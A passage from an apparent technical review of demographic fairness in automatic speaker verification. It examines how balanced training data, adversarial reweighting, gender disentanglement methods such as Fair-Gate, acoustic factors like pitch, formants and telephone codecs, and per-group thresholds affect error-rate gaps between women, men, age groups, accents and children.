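|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Age group | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| ResNet-34 | Gender | 11% | 11% | 43% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | Age group | 9% | 7% | 20% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | Gender | 13% | 10% | 36% | 33% |
| X-vector | Age group | 8% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
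| X-vector | Gender | 11% | 11% | 30% | 31% |

Balancing the training data hardly reduced accuracy, although the balanced set had a tenth as many people. It narrowed the gaps between women and men in most comparisons. One exception that matters for a bank is that neither ResNet's gender gap in false accepts narrowed at the threshold that allowed 1% false accepts. Balancing also narrowed the gaps between people under and over 40, but not in every network. Fenu and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but does not guarantee fairness.

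The balanced set contains 310 women, 72% fewer than the 1,118 in the unbalanced set. If gender gaps narrowed anyway, women's share of the training data may matter as well as their number. The gap may also have narrowed because the model got worse for men, who lost 94% of their training speakers. But this can't fully explain the change, because women and men were equally common in the test and the overall EER did not rise, so any loss for men must have come with a similar gain for women. The sets also differ in the amount of speech per person, since the balanced one includes at most 50 recordings from each speaker.

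The threshold also affects how fair a model trained on balanced data looks. *To train or not to train adversarially* (Peri, Somandepalli and Narayanan, 2022) measured gender gaps in such models at many thresholds. The gaps were larger at lower thresholds, which reject fewer genuine speakers. The paper used the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which is based on absolute differences. A low threshold accepts more impostors of both genders, so the difference between the two false accept rates would tend to grow even if their ratio stayed the same.

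### Giving more weight to poorly served speakers

Balancing requires labels for every training speaker and usually means discarding data. Jin and colleagues tried to avoid both with adversarial reweighting, which trains two networks against each other. The main network learns to recognise speakers, while a smaller one, the adversary, is trained to find the speakers the main network handles badly and give them more weight in training.

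At each step, the main network receives two clips from each of 200 people. For each person it has to match one clip to the right one among the 200 others, and its loss is higher the less probability it gives to the correct match. The adversary takes the speaker embeddings as input and gives each speaker i a number fᵢ between 0 and 1. In the basic version of the method, the weight on that speaker's loss is

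λᵢ = 1 + fᵢ / (average f in the batch)

If the adversary gives three speakers a score of 0.1 and a fourth a score of 0.9, the average is 0.3, so the first three have a weight of 1.33 and the fourth has a weight of 4. The researchers alternate between updating the adversary to maximize the total weighted loss, which shifts weight towards the hardest speakers, and updating the main network to minimize the same loss. Neither network needs gender or nationality labels, and the researchers discard the adversary after training.

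Two versions gave the lowest overall EER. One sorts the speakers into 128 clusters of similar voices and bases the weights on the clusters. The other combines the weights of two speakers, so that training can concentrate on pairs of people whom the model confuses. All figures are EERs:

| Training | All | Women | Men | US | UK | Other nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.17% | 0.69% | 1.39% | 1.09% | 0.72% | 1.22% |
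| Weights by cluster | 1.08% | 0.63% | 1.27% | 1.07% | 0.69% | 1.16% |
| Weights by pair | 1.08% | 0.67% | 1.25% | 1.04% | 0.76% | 1.22% |

Every setting the team tried gave a lower overall EER than ordinary training, so the method probably improves accuracy. Its effect on fairness is smaller. Weighting by pair reduced the gender gap from 0.70 to 0.58 points, but men's EER was still 1.9 times women's, compared with 2.0 times before. Weighting by cluster did not change the ratio.

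The results for nationality are weaker still. Jin and colleagues count weights by pair as an improvement because the standard deviation of the three groups' EERs fell from 0.21 to 0.19. But the EER for other nationalities, the worst-served group, did not change, and the EER for UK speakers, the best-served group, rose. If the UK EER had stayed at 0.72%, the standard deviation would still have been 0.21. Cluster weights did better by a more useful standard, since they lowered the EER for all three groups, and most for other nationalities. Jin and colleagues suggest that nationality is a more ambiguous label than gender, and that a single group for everyone outside the US and the UK combines many different kinds of speaker.

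Men gained the most from reweighting, although they were already the majority in the training data. Adversarial reweighting gives more weight to speakers with a high loss, whether or not they are rare. This is useful for helping speakers the system serves badly, but it makes the result weak evidence about whether a shortage of data caused the gap.

Simple weighting by group can also make performance worse. Shen and colleagues took models trained on unequal numbers of women and men and continued training them on batches that alternated between the genders. They reduced the weight of the majority's batches in proportion to the imbalance, to one ninth for a ratio of nine to one. Error rates became significantly worse for each gender and overall. Separate encoders for women and men worked better. Estevez and Ferrer's balancing worked for most accents, but it changed only the scoring, not the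 embeddings.

Peri and colleagues used an adversary for a different purpose. They trained it to predict the speaker's gender from the embedding, and trained the main network to prevent this. This reduced the gender gap compared with balancing alone but made the system less accurate overall, because a difference in gender is useful evidence that two recordings come from different people. When they instead trained the network to predict gender as a second task, the gap also shrank and the system remained accurate, so a system can reduce the gap without discarding gender information.

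### Balancing four attributes at once

The most recent test comes from research on software that disguises voices, which testers attack with speaker verification. In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) asked whether unbalanced data makes these attacks succeed more often against some groups. They selected 1,000 people from VoxCeleb2, roughly balanced across gender, four age bands, four English accents and three levels of pitch, and drew another 1,000 at random for comparison. On each set, they trained four verification models with unaltered speech and three kinds of disguised speech, giving 16 combinations of model and speech type.

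Balancing the training data had the predicted effect on gender differences. On a balanced test, men were easier to recognise than women in 75% of the combinations when models were trained on the random set. After balanced training, the split was close to even, at 44% to 56%. Speakers with Indian accents were rarely the hardest or easiest to recognise on the balanced test, whichever training set the models used.

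Balancing the training data did not help with the age gap. Speakers aged 60 and over were the hardest group to recognise in six of 16 combinations (38%) with random training data and seven (44%) with balanced data, where chance would give 25%. Dufour and colleagues describe this as a worsening, but the difference is a single combination. A shortage of older speech can't explain why the problem persisted, because the balanced set has 91 hours of speech from people aged 60 and over, more than from any other age band, and 55 hours from those aged 18 to 24. High-pitched voices were also easier for the models to recognise, and balancing increased that advantage.

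These are the EERs on unaltered speech when both the training and test data were balanced:

| Model | Women | Men | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet | 1.13% | 1.57% | 1.62% | 0.84% | 1.72% | 1.51% |
| ResNet-101 | 1.95% | 1.36% | 1.63% | 0.85% | 1.53% | 2.51% |
| ECAPA-ssl | 4.40% | 2.10% | 2.50% | 3.17% | 2.30% | 5.84% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 1.08% | 0.47% | 0.11% | 0.68% | 0.78% | 1.50% |

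Three of the four models had a higher EER for women, and the same three had their highest EER for people aged 60 and over. But all four were tested on the same speakers, only 12 of whom were 60 or over. That age group has 120 genuine trials, so one extra false reject raises its false reject rate by 0.8 points. The table can't show whether a real gap remains on ordinary speech after balanced training.

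The training data may also be less balanced by age than it appears, because software estimated the speakers' ages. The software was 74% accurate on a sample of 200, and the researchers had no other source to check its estimates against for 554 of the 1,000 training speakers.

Balancing training data has had mixed results in related tasks too. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) found that training voice disorder detection software on batches balanced by age, gender and diagnosis did not significantly improve performance. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), on detecting faked audio, cites research on faked video in which balanced training reduced gaps between groups but did not eliminate them.

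### Why equal numbers are not equal variety

Across these experiments, balancing reduced gender gaps most reliably, especially where the original imbalance was extreme. Results for age are inconsistent. Estevez and Ferrer had the clearest success with accent, mainly by correcting scores that were too high. In Chen and colleagues' small identification test, balancing the racial groups did not remove the differences between them.

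One reason is that some groups are more varied than others. VoxAnon's training set has 250 people aged 18 to 24 and another 250 aged 60 and over. The older group spans several decades, in which voices change in different ways and at different speeds, so it probably needs more people to cover its range equally well. The same applies to accents. A hundred speakers with Indian accents may have a dozen first languages between them, while a hundred from one English city may sound much more alike.

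Balancing each attribute separately can also leave some combinations of attributes underrepresented. VoxAnon's two genders, four age bands and four accents make 32 combinations. An even spread of 1,000 speakers would put about 31 in each, but the set could have equal totals for every attribute and still contain hardly any older women with Indian accents.

The number of speakers also doesn't measure how much the network can learn from each person. In Shen and colleagues' evenly split set, the 1,250 women had about 6% fewer recordings than the 1,250 men. A network also learns less about how a voice varies from 20 clips of one interview than from 20 clips recorded in different years and rooms and on different microphones.

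Increasing the weight of a small group adds no variety. When Shen and colleagues gave 250 men the same influence as 2,250 women, the network still had only 250 men's voices to learn from, and may have fitted them too closely. Discarding speakers from the larger groups shrinks the training set, because the smallest group then limits its size. VoxCeleb2 has an average of about 27 speakers for each nationality other than American, so a version balanced by nationality would have to leave out most nationalities or most of its speakers.

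## Are some voices harder to tell apart, or do models learn the wrong cues?

Balancing the training data narrowed gender gaps but left others, notably for older speakers. One possible reason is that some voices contain less of the information that distinguishes people, or lose more of it on the way to the system. Another is that networks learn cues that work better for some groups than for others, for example by using gender as a shortcut to identity. Better training can replace a bad cue, but it can't recover details that a phone line has removed. Chen and colleagues attributed the gender gap in their identification test to a mixture of the two, based on formant measurements that may be unreliable. Experiments that change the sound or the model provide better evidence.

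### Pitch, harmonics and formants

When someone speaks a vowel, their vocal folds open and close at a regular rate called the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. It is around 100 to 120 Hz (cycles per second) for many men, 200 Hz for many women and 300 Hz for young children. The folds also produce harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency. The throat and mouth amplify the harmonics near their own resonances, creating peaks called formants.

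A simple model treats the vocal tract as a tube that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Its nth resonance is at

Fₙ = (2n − 1) · c / (4L)

where c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm air, and L is the length of the tube. A 17.5-centimetre tube, roughly a man's, has resonances at 500, 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 Hz. A 14.5-centimetre tube, roughly a woman's, has them at about 600, 1,810, 3,020 and 4,220 Hz. Real vocal tracts are not even tubes, and their individual shapes move the formants in ways that help to identify a speaker.

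A resonance affects the sound of a vowel only where there is a harmonic to amplify. A voice at 100 Hz has 40 harmonics up to 4,000 Hz, a voice at 200 Hz has 20, and one at 300 Hz has 13, so a higher voice has fewer harmonics from which to estimate the resonances. For example, a resonance at 500 Hz coincides with a harmonic of the 100 Hz voice but falls midway between the 200 Hz voice's harmonics at 400 and 600 Hz. If this made voices hard to tell apart, women and young children, whose voices are usually higher, should have higher error rates.

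The evidence that high-pitched voices are harder to tell apart is mixed. Kindergarten children had by far the highest error rates in Zheng and colleagues' test, but young children also have less control over their speech, which may have contributed. In the VoxAnon experiment, the models recognised high-pitched voices more easily. The wide spacing between harmonics may matter less than the arithmetic suggests because pitch rises and falls within a sentence. These changes move the harmonics across the vocal tract's resonances, so a network that pools hundreds of frames can fill in some of the gaps.

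### What phone lines and the mel scale leave out

Traditional telephone networks sample sound 8,000 times per second, so they can't carry anything above 4,000 Hz. In the tube model, that limit keeps a man's first four resonances but only a woman's first three. The missing frequencies may help distinguish speakers. *Mel, Linear, and Antimel Frequency Cepstral Coefficients in Broad Phonetic Regions* (Lei and Lopez, 2009) cites a 2007 finding by Lu and Dang that some frequencies, mainly outside the telephone band, separate speakers better because of differences in anatomy.

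Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, measured how codecs, the programs that compress audio for transmission, affect women's and men's speech. They passed 6,300 English recordings of 630 Americans through several codecs and used software to predict how good the results would sound compared with the originals. Women's speech lost more quality with every codec. The gap between the average scores was largest for G.711 µ-law, a standard telephone codec, at 1.24 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a random recording of a man would score higher than one of a woman about 81% of the time. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations for Opus, a codec for internet calls, at 8 kilobits per second, and 0.18 for EnCodec, which uses a neural network, at 6 kilobits per second.

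The telephone codecs are still in heavy use. Infobip, a communications company where all three researchers work, handled about 4.3 billion calls with the two versions of G.711 in the second half of 2024. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* gives these codecs as an example of an engineering choice that seems neutral but has unequal effects. Altwlkany and colleagues found no bias by age, US dialect region or race, so codecs probably don't explain the gaps between those groups.

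However, a codec could lower the predicted sound quality of a woman's voice without making the voice harder to verify. In the 2024 NIST data, which included telephone calls, one of Villalba and colleagues' systems had the same equal error rate (EER) for women and men. Either the calls did little harm to women's results or something else compensated.

More information may disappear when the system measures the sound. Most systems space their frequency bands on the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch:

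mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Bands spaced equally on the mel scale are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. With 80 bands up to 8,000 Hz, about 28 cover the lowest 1,000 Hz and about four cover the highest 1,000 Hz. Engineers developed mel features for turning speech into text, where differences between speakers are a source of error. Speaker recognition depends on those differences, so Kinnunen (2004) calls its adoption of mel features "somewhat ironical".

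*Linear versus Mel Frequency Cepstral Coefficients for Speaker Recognition* compares mel features with linear features, which use evenly spaced frequency bands. On NIST's 2010 evaluation, linear features gave consistently better results with two kinds of system, mainly because they improved performance on women's trials. The paper attributes this to women's shorter vocal tracts, which produce higher formants that linear features capture better. Because the speakers and recordings stayed the same, this is the clearest experimental support for the acoustic explanation. The disadvantage for women was also partly a design choice, since engineers could have spaced the bands differently. But both systems predate current neural networks, which may make better use of the mel bands.

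### A few speakers cause many of the errors

Speakers of the same gender also differ greatly in how well systems recognise them. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) describes four types of speaker, named after animals. Sheep are the majority, for whom systems work normally. Goats are hard to recognise and cause many false rejects. Lambs cause many false accepts because other people's voices easily match their profiles. Wolves also cause many false accepts, because their own voices easily match other people's profiles.

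To test whether such people exist, Doddington and colleagues analysed scores from NIST's 1998 evaluation. They used only women's recordings from one type of telephone microphone, so that neither gender nor microphone type could explain the results. Genuine scores differed between speakers by more than chance would explain, and so did impostor scores, whether grouped by the owner of the profile or by the impostor. The researchers think speakers probably lie on a continuum rather than in four distinct classes, and they warn that the phones people used may account for some of the differences.

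In their most striking result, the most goat-like 25% of speakers caused 75% of the false rejects, but this figure is based on very few errors. The ranking covered 39 speakers, who had at most about 420 genuine trials in total. At this analysis's 1% false reject rate, that would mean about four errors, so the 75% may be three of the four. The score differences are much stronger evidence than this figure.

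*Finding Difficult Speakers in Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Stoll, 2011) used a larger dataset of 416 speakers from NIST's 2008 evaluation, with 22,210 genuine trials and 453,600 impostor trials. Half of the false rejects came from 15% to 25% of the speakers, as did half of the false accepts. The concentration of false rejects partly reflects how much each person was recorded, because the number of genuine trials grows roughly with the square of the number of recordings. This doesn't affect the result for false accepts, since every pair of speakers had the same number of impostor trials.

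The thesis also tested whether simple measurements could predict which pairs of people a system would confuse. Of the basic acoustic measures, the best was the distance between two speakers' average first, second and third formants. Comparing statistical models of the two voices worked even better. These measures identified the difficult pairs for many systems, so some pairs of voices are acoustically similar and the confusion isn't specific to one model. This doesn't show that women's formants differ less from speaker to speaker than men's do, which would have to be true for acoustic similarity to explain a gender gap.

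Stoll found that men's genuine scores were higher on average than women's on an older set of telephone calls. Speakers' level of education had no significant effect on these scores, and dialect had only a small effect, among men. Impostor scores depended on whether the two speakers were within five years of each other in age, presumably because people of similar ages sound more alike.

Such differences between individuals are one reason results for small groups are unreliable. Doddington and colleagues cite an analysis of 1997 data in which choosing different random sets of speakers changed the false accept rate by a factor of nine at the same false reject rate.

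### How gender can become a shortcut

The explanation that models learn the wrong cues starts from the fact that speaker embeddings contain information about gender, age and accent as well as identity. Researchers measure this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict, for instance, gender from the embeddings. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a network on English speech from Common Voice. A simple probe predicted gender from its embeddings with 90% accuracy. Accuracy was only 38% for three age groups and 26% for five accents, not much better than picking a group at random.

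About 80% of the speakers were men, so a probe that always predicted "man" would also have scored about 80% for gender. But the classifiers that Netzorg and colleagues trained on other models' embeddings scored 97% and 99%, so embeddings almost certainly contain information about gender. When Shen and colleagues plotted the embeddings from a model trained on equal numbers of women and men, the two genders mostly occupied separate regions.

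Relying on gender helps the system reject impostors of the other gender, but it can replace more detailed information about identity. In the training set with 250 women and 2,250 men, recognising that a voice is a woman's rules out 90% of the possible speakers, while recognising a man's voice rules out only 10%. Learning the details that distinguish one woman from another therefore helps the network less during training. Gender cues are no use in a test where the customer and the impostor are both women.

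*Fair-Gate* (Qu, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shortcut learning from feature entanglement. In shortcut learning, the network relies on a link between gender and identity that happens to exist in its training data and that works better for one group than the other. In entanglement, the same features indicate both gender and identity. Formants, for example, depend on vocal tract length, which differs on average between women and men but also from one woman to another. Removing those features to hide gender would also make women harder to tell apart from each other. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* contrasts speech with text and images, where an editor can delete a gendered word or crop out a face.

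If the network is only using gender as a shortcut, making gender less useful in training should narrow the gap without increasing errors in telling apart people of the same gender. If the features are entangled, suppressing gender should increase those errors. If the recordings lack the necessary detail, changes to training should do little to close the gap. Four studies that changed training or embeddings provide evidence on these predictions.

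### Separate encoders for women and men

Shen and colleagues designed the group-adapted fusion network to improve results when one gender is rare in the training data. They train an encoder, the part of the system that produces embeddings, on all speakers. They then make two copies and continue training one on women only and the other on men only. To compare two recordings, each of the three encoders gives a cosine similarity, and a small network combines these into a single score. Users don't have to state their gender, because every recording goes through all three encoders.

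These are the EERs after training on nine women for every man. The figures for the larger single network follow from the published improvements over it:

| System | Parameters | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.4 million | 3.52% | 7.22% | 3.70 points |
| Larger single network | 5.6 million | 3.35% | 6.81% | 3.46 points |
| Group-adapted fusion network | 4.3 million | 3.12% | 5.88% | 2.76 points |

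The fusion network reduced men's EER by 19% compared with the small network, although it learned from the same 250 men. It also did better than a single network with more parameters, so its size doesn't explain the improvement. The recordings must therefore have contained useful information about men's identities that the single networks hadn't learned. Men's EER was still 1.9 times women's. When the researchers used only the encoder adapted to one gender, results for the other got worse. They suggest that training on one gender makes a network lose features it needs for the other.

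In the same experiment, the gap between women and men almost disappeared after balanced training. If women's voices were much harder to tell apart, women should still have done clearly worse, so this result limits how much of the gap acoustics can explain. However, the test used mixed-gender impostors, which would make any difficulty in telling women apart less visible.

### Removing gender information or adding it

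Peri and colleagues took embeddings from an existing model trained on balanced Common Voice data and converted each into a list of 128 numbers, meant to contain the speaker's identity, and a list of 32 numbers, meant to contain everything else. Training penalises the system when one list can be predicted from the other. A classifier also tries to predict gender from the identity list. In the adversarial version, training penalises the system when the classifier succeeds, while in the multi-task version it rewards the system.

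The researchers summarised fairness as the area under a curve of the Fairness Discrepancy Rate. That area can be converted into an average difference between the false accept rates of women and men, over thresholds that accept 1% to 10% of impostors overall:

| System | EER | Average gap in false accept rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced training data | 3.8% | 6.4 points |
| Balanced training data | 2.5% | 3.9 points |
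| Multi-task, two lists | 2.7% | 0.8 points |
| Adversarial, two lists | 3.9% | 0.8 points |
| Multi-task, one list | 2.7% | 5.2 points |
| Adversarial, one list | 2.8% | 0.5 points |

Before the conversion, women had higher impostor scores than men, and therefore more false accepts at a shared threshold. Genuine scores hardly differed, and the average gap in false reject rates was only 0.7 points with balanced training data. But in Stoll's older telephone data, women had lower genuine scores. An acoustic disadvantage that affected all systems alike would more likely produce the same pattern each time.

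With two lists, training the system to keep gender information cut the gap in false accept rates by about four fifths, with no significant loss of accuracy. The same training widened the gap with one list, so adding gender as a training task is not a remedy by itself.

The adversarial version with two lists lost accuracy, which seems to support the idea that gender and identity are entangled. The trials appear to have paired only people of the same gender, so the loss can't come from being worse at rejecting impostors of the other gender. Removing gender information may therefore have removed some of what distinguishes two women or two men. However, the simpler adversarial version had the smallest gap and an EER of only 2.8%, so most of the loss may have come from the training method rather than from a necessary link between gender and identity.

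The improvements also did not transfer reliably to other speech. On VoxCeleb1-H, the gap was 4.0 points with balanced training data, 3.1 with the two-list multi-task version and 5.7 with the two-list adversarial version. All the systems had EERs of about 30% on that list, so they were hardly usable there. The gap in false accept rates could also narrow only because women's and men's scores moved closer together, without the system becoming any better at telling women apart.

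### Fair-Gate

Fair-Gate aims to deal with shortcuts and entanglement at the same time. It builds on ECAPA-TDNN and adds a gate that divides the network's intermediate features between two branches. If **U** is the table of features over time, the gate calculates a number between 0 and 1 for every entry. With these numbers in a table **A**, the two branches receive

**U**(identity) = **A** ⊙ **U**

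**U**(sex) = (1 − **A**) ⊙ **U**

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The two parts always add up to the original features, so the gate moves information between the branches without deleting it. If an entry is 10 and its gate value is 0.8, the identity branch receives 8 and the sex branch 2. The sex branch learns to predict whether the speaker is a woman or a man, and Qu and colleagues discard it after training. Only the identity branch produces the embedding used for verification.

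A separate penalty is meant to discourage shortcuts. During training, the system calculates the average loss for women and for men, and then adds a penalty based on how far apart they are:

penalty = ½ · [(R(women) − R̄)² + (R(men) − R̄)²]

Here R is the average loss for each group and R̄ is the mean of the two. If the losses are 1.4 for women and 1.0 for men, R̄ is 1.2 and the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is zero when the two losses are equal. The training also includes an adversary that discourages the identity embedding from revealing sex. Another classifier supplies the sex labels, so any mistakes it makes affect the training.

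The researchers trained Fair-Gate and three comparison systems on VoxCeleb2. The table shows EERs and the GARBE index, where 0 means equal error rates for women and men:

| System | VoxCeleb1-O | VoxCeleb1-E | VoxCeleb1-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.12%, 0.16 | 1.34%, 0.11 | 2.62%, 0.10 |
| ECAPA-TDNN with adversary | 0.98%, 0.22 | 1.25%, 0.12 | 2.57%, 0.10 |
| VoxDisentangler | 0.82%, 0.17 | 1.15%, 0.11 | 2.40%, 0.10 |
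| Fair-Gate | 0.92%, 0.26 | 1.11%, 0.05 | 2.25%, 0.07 |

On the two longer lists, Fair-Gate was the most accurate and the fairest system. With two groups, a GARBE of 0.10 means that error rates are about 22% higher for one sex than the other, if both kinds of error are equally uneven. A GARBE of 0.07 means they are about 15% higher, so the improvement on the hardest list is modest. On VoxCeleb1-O, Fair-Gate had the most uneven error rates of the four systems, but that list has only 40 speakers.

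Adding only an adversary to ECAPA-TDNN slightly improved accuracy on all three lists but did not make the system fairer on any of them. The accuracy gain is hard to reconcile with strong entanglement, which should have lowered accuracy. The lack of improvement in fairness suggests that hiding gender is not enough to remove a gap. But Qu and colleagues do not report how much information about sex the adversary removed, and it may have been very little.

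The researchers tested Fair-Gate on VoxCeleb1-H with its parts removed one at a time. Without the penalty for unequal losses, the EER rose from 2.25% to 2.55% and GARBE from 0.07 to 0.08. Without training the sex branch to predict sex, they rose to 2.66% and 0.09. Removing the adversary changed almost nothing. If the published results are correct, the measures against shortcuts and entanglement each helped a little, though the differences in GARBE are tiny. However, all six numbers published for the test without sex prediction are identical to those for the test without the rule that controls how much the gate sends to each branch, which is unlikely for two different changes.

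The paper's false accept and false reject rates by sex may also have been swapped. It gives Fair-Gate's false accept rates as 3.80% for men and 4.49% for women, at a threshold meant to accept 1% of impostors. The reported false reject rates, 0.96% and 1.07%, fit that threshold much better. If the rates were swapped, the gap between men and women would lie mainly in false rejects, whereas Qu and colleagues conclude that it lies mainly in false accepts.

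### Suppressing gender, age and accent together

Olijslager and colleagues tried to remove three kinds of information at once. Their network, trained with a method called SimCLR, learns without speaker labels by making two altered copies of the same clip similar to each other and different from other clips. They added adversaries for gender, age and accent, and used a technique called gradient reversal to adjust the main network in the direction that makes the adversaries' predictions worse. The researchers increased the strength of this adjustment in five steps and repeated the test on Sonos, a set of requests to voice assistants:

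| Strength | EER, Common Voice | Gender probe accuracy, Common Voice | EER, Sonos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.7% | 33.0% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | – | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 29.2% | – | 43.0% |
| 1.0 | 31.1% | 85.4% | 42.8% |
| 2.0 | 32.1% | 80.9% | 43.6% |
| 5.0 | 40.1% | 67.5% | 46.4% |

The table omits the probe's accuracy at strengths of 0.2 and 0.5 because the published figures are identical to those for the original network. The text and tables also give different EERs for the weakest setting.

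Verification on Common Voice got worse at every step, while a more flexible probe's accuracy for age and accent hardly changed. The researchers conclude that verification depends heavily on gender. The result fits entanglement, but the choice of impostors may be a simpler explanation. If they were chosen at random, about 32% would be of the other gender. A system that recognised only gender would then have an EER of about 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing gender information would therefore raise the EER even if every other feature survived. Results for same-gender pairs would show how much of the loss comes from this effect.

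The network also had an EER above 20%, so it probably relied more on broad differences such as gender than a modern system with an EER of 1% would.

In a second experiment, the researchers split the embedding into a demographic part and a remainder, somewhat as Fair-Gate does. The remainder gave EERs from 41% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%, yet a probe could still identify gender from it with 58% to 70% accuracy. The method destroyed almost all the information about identity while leaving some about gender. This looks more like a training failure than proof that identity and gender are inseparable.

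Before suppression, the EER on Sonos was 39.3% for women and 32.7% for men. Olijslager and colleagues did not report separate error rates after suppression, so the study can't show whether removing demographic information made the system fairer.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A direct test of the acoustic explanation would keep the trained model the same and change only the recordings. Software can raise the pitch of a recording while leaving the formants roughly unchanged. If this made men harder to tell apart, the wide spacing of the harmonics would be a likely cause, provided that the processing did no harm. Researchers could also pass the same recordings through a telephone codec and compare the increase in verification errors for women and for men. Neither experiment appears in these studies. The comparison of mel and evenly spaced features comes closest, but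 the researchers had to build new systems for each set of features.

To test for shortcuts, researchers would instead keep the voices the same and change what the model can gain from knowing their gender. They could train one model only on comparisons between people of the same gender and another on mixed comparisons, with equal numbers of women and men in both. If the first model was just as accurate but had a smaller gap between genders on same-gender trials, the mixed comparisons would have taught the second model a shortcut. To detect entanglement, researchers would also need to measure how each gender's error rate changes as gender information disappears from the embeddings. Each existing study covers only part of this. Olijslager and colleagues measured how much gender information remained, and Qu and colleagues measured the gap in performance.

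Current evidence favors learned cues as the explanation for the gender gap, because changing the training data reversed the gap and further processing of finished embeddings removed most of it. Acoustic differences may still add to the errors for women, especially over the telephone. Estevez and Ferrer's balancing experiment suggests that training is also a major cause of the accent gap. The causes of age differences are less clear. Young children remained harder to verify than older ones even after training on children's speech, and no experiment has separated the effects of their higher pitch, their less consistent speech and the way the model learned.

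## How much of the gap comes from using one threshold for everyone?

Changing the threshold takes minutes, but retraining a model is slow, and a company that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to do it. It therefore matters how much of a gap comes from the threshold and how much from the model's ability to tell people apart.

In the earlier invented example, groups A and C are equally easy to verify, but all of C's scores are 0.10 higher. A shared threshold of 0.45 therefore lets in far more of C's impostors than A's, and giving C its own threshold of 0.55 removes the difference.

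Another group, B, has genuine scores that average 0.70, like A's, and impostor scores that average 0.30, like C's, again with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.45, B has the same false accept rate as C, 6.7%, so the two cases would look the same in an audit that measured only false accepts. B's best threshold is 0.50, where both of its error rates are 2.3%. That is still almost four times A's 0.62%, because B's genuine and impostor averages are four standard deviations apart, compared with five for A.

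If both errors count equally, B's average error rate is 3.7% at the shared threshold and 2.3% at its own threshold. The shared threshold therefore accounts for about 45% of the gap between B and A, and poorer separation accounts for the other 55%. A bank that required a false accept rate of 0.62% for everyone would have to set B's threshold at 0.55 and would then refuse 6.7% of B's genuine callers. A separate threshold lets the bank reduce one type of error for B by accepting more of the other, but no threshold lowers both to A's rates.

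### The threshold's share in the VoxCeleb audit

In their 2022 audit, Toussaint Hutiri and Ding calculated how much each group would gain from its own threshold:

threshold ratio = group's detection cost at the shared threshold / group's detection cost at its own best threshold

The ratio averaged 1.37 for the nine groups of women and 1.09 for the nine groups of men, so women seemed to have much more to gain. These are the costs for some of the groups:

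| Group | Speakers | Cost at shared threshold | Cost at own threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 0.130 | 0.122 | 1.07 |
| US women | 368 | 0.142 | 0.140 | 1.01 |
| UK men | 127 | 0.148 | 0.140 | 1.06 |
| UK women | 88 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 1.31 |
| Indian men | 15 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 1.32 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 0.398 | 0.396 | 1.01 |
| Indian women | 11 | 0.400 | 0.318 | 1.26 |
| Italian women | 5 | 0.276 | 0.104 | 2.65 |

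The average for women depends heavily on five Italian speakers and falls to 1.20 without them. If every speaker counts equally instead of every group, the averages are nearly the same, at 1.10 for women and 1.07 for men. US women, who make up 70% of the women in the test, would gain less from having their own threshold than US men would.

The share of the gender gap that comes from using one threshold also depends on whether every group or every speaker counts equally. When every group counts equally, women's average cost is 0.057 higher than men's with a shared threshold and 0.020 higher with separate thresholds, so the shared threshold accounts for about two thirds of the gap. When every speaker counts equally, the gap falls only from 0.029 to 0.021, so the shared threshold accounts for about a quarter of it.

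Even these shares may be too high. The researchers chose each group's best threshold using the same trials they used to calculate its cost, so a separate threshold could never look worse than the shared one. When a group has only five or ten speakers, the best threshold can also fit quirks of those few voices, and it would probably work less well for other people in the same demographic.

Separate thresholds by nationality and gender would help some groups much more than others. They would close about half of the detection cost gap between UK women and US men, and almost two thirds of the gap between Indian men and US men. They would close only about a quarter of the gap for Indian women, whose cost at their own threshold is still 2.6 times that of US men. Norwegian men would gain almost nothing. UK women and Indian women both resemble group B, because their higher costs come partly from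 the shared threshold and partly from poorer score separation.

### Separate thresholds for men, women and children

Few researchers have tested separate thresholds as a remedy. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* gives one example for speaker verification, *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding*, by Jain and Wang of the US cable company Comcast. Comcast's customers use voice remote controls that several family members may share.

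Jain and Wang started from a limit on false accepts that every group had to meet. With a shared threshold, the group with the highest impostor scores determines how strict the system must be for everyone. For adults, the limit was 1% and women needed the higher threshold. For children, it was 10% and the youngest group, grades 1 to 5, needed the highest. The table shows what happened to the other groups when they got their own thresholds:

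| Speakers | Shared threshold | Own threshold | False reject rate, shared | False reject rate, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, ordinary training data | 0.34 | 0.30 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Men, training data balanced by gender | 0.34 | 0.31 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Children, grades 6–7 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 75% | 38% |
| Children, grades 8–10 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 83% | 8% |

The second row comes from a model trained on 2,858 women and 2,858 men. Balancing the training data reduced the difference between the two thresholds only from 0.04 to 0.03, so a shared threshold was still unfair.

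A separate threshold makes a large difference for teenagers. One strict enough for the youngest children would make the system almost useless for grades 8 to 10, but it would be usable with a threshold set for those grades. Grades 6 and 7 gain much less. Even at their own threshold, the system rejects 38% of them, nearly five times the rate for the older children, so most of the remaining gap comes from the model's poor separation of speakers in those grades. Jain and Wang had not trained the model on children's speech.

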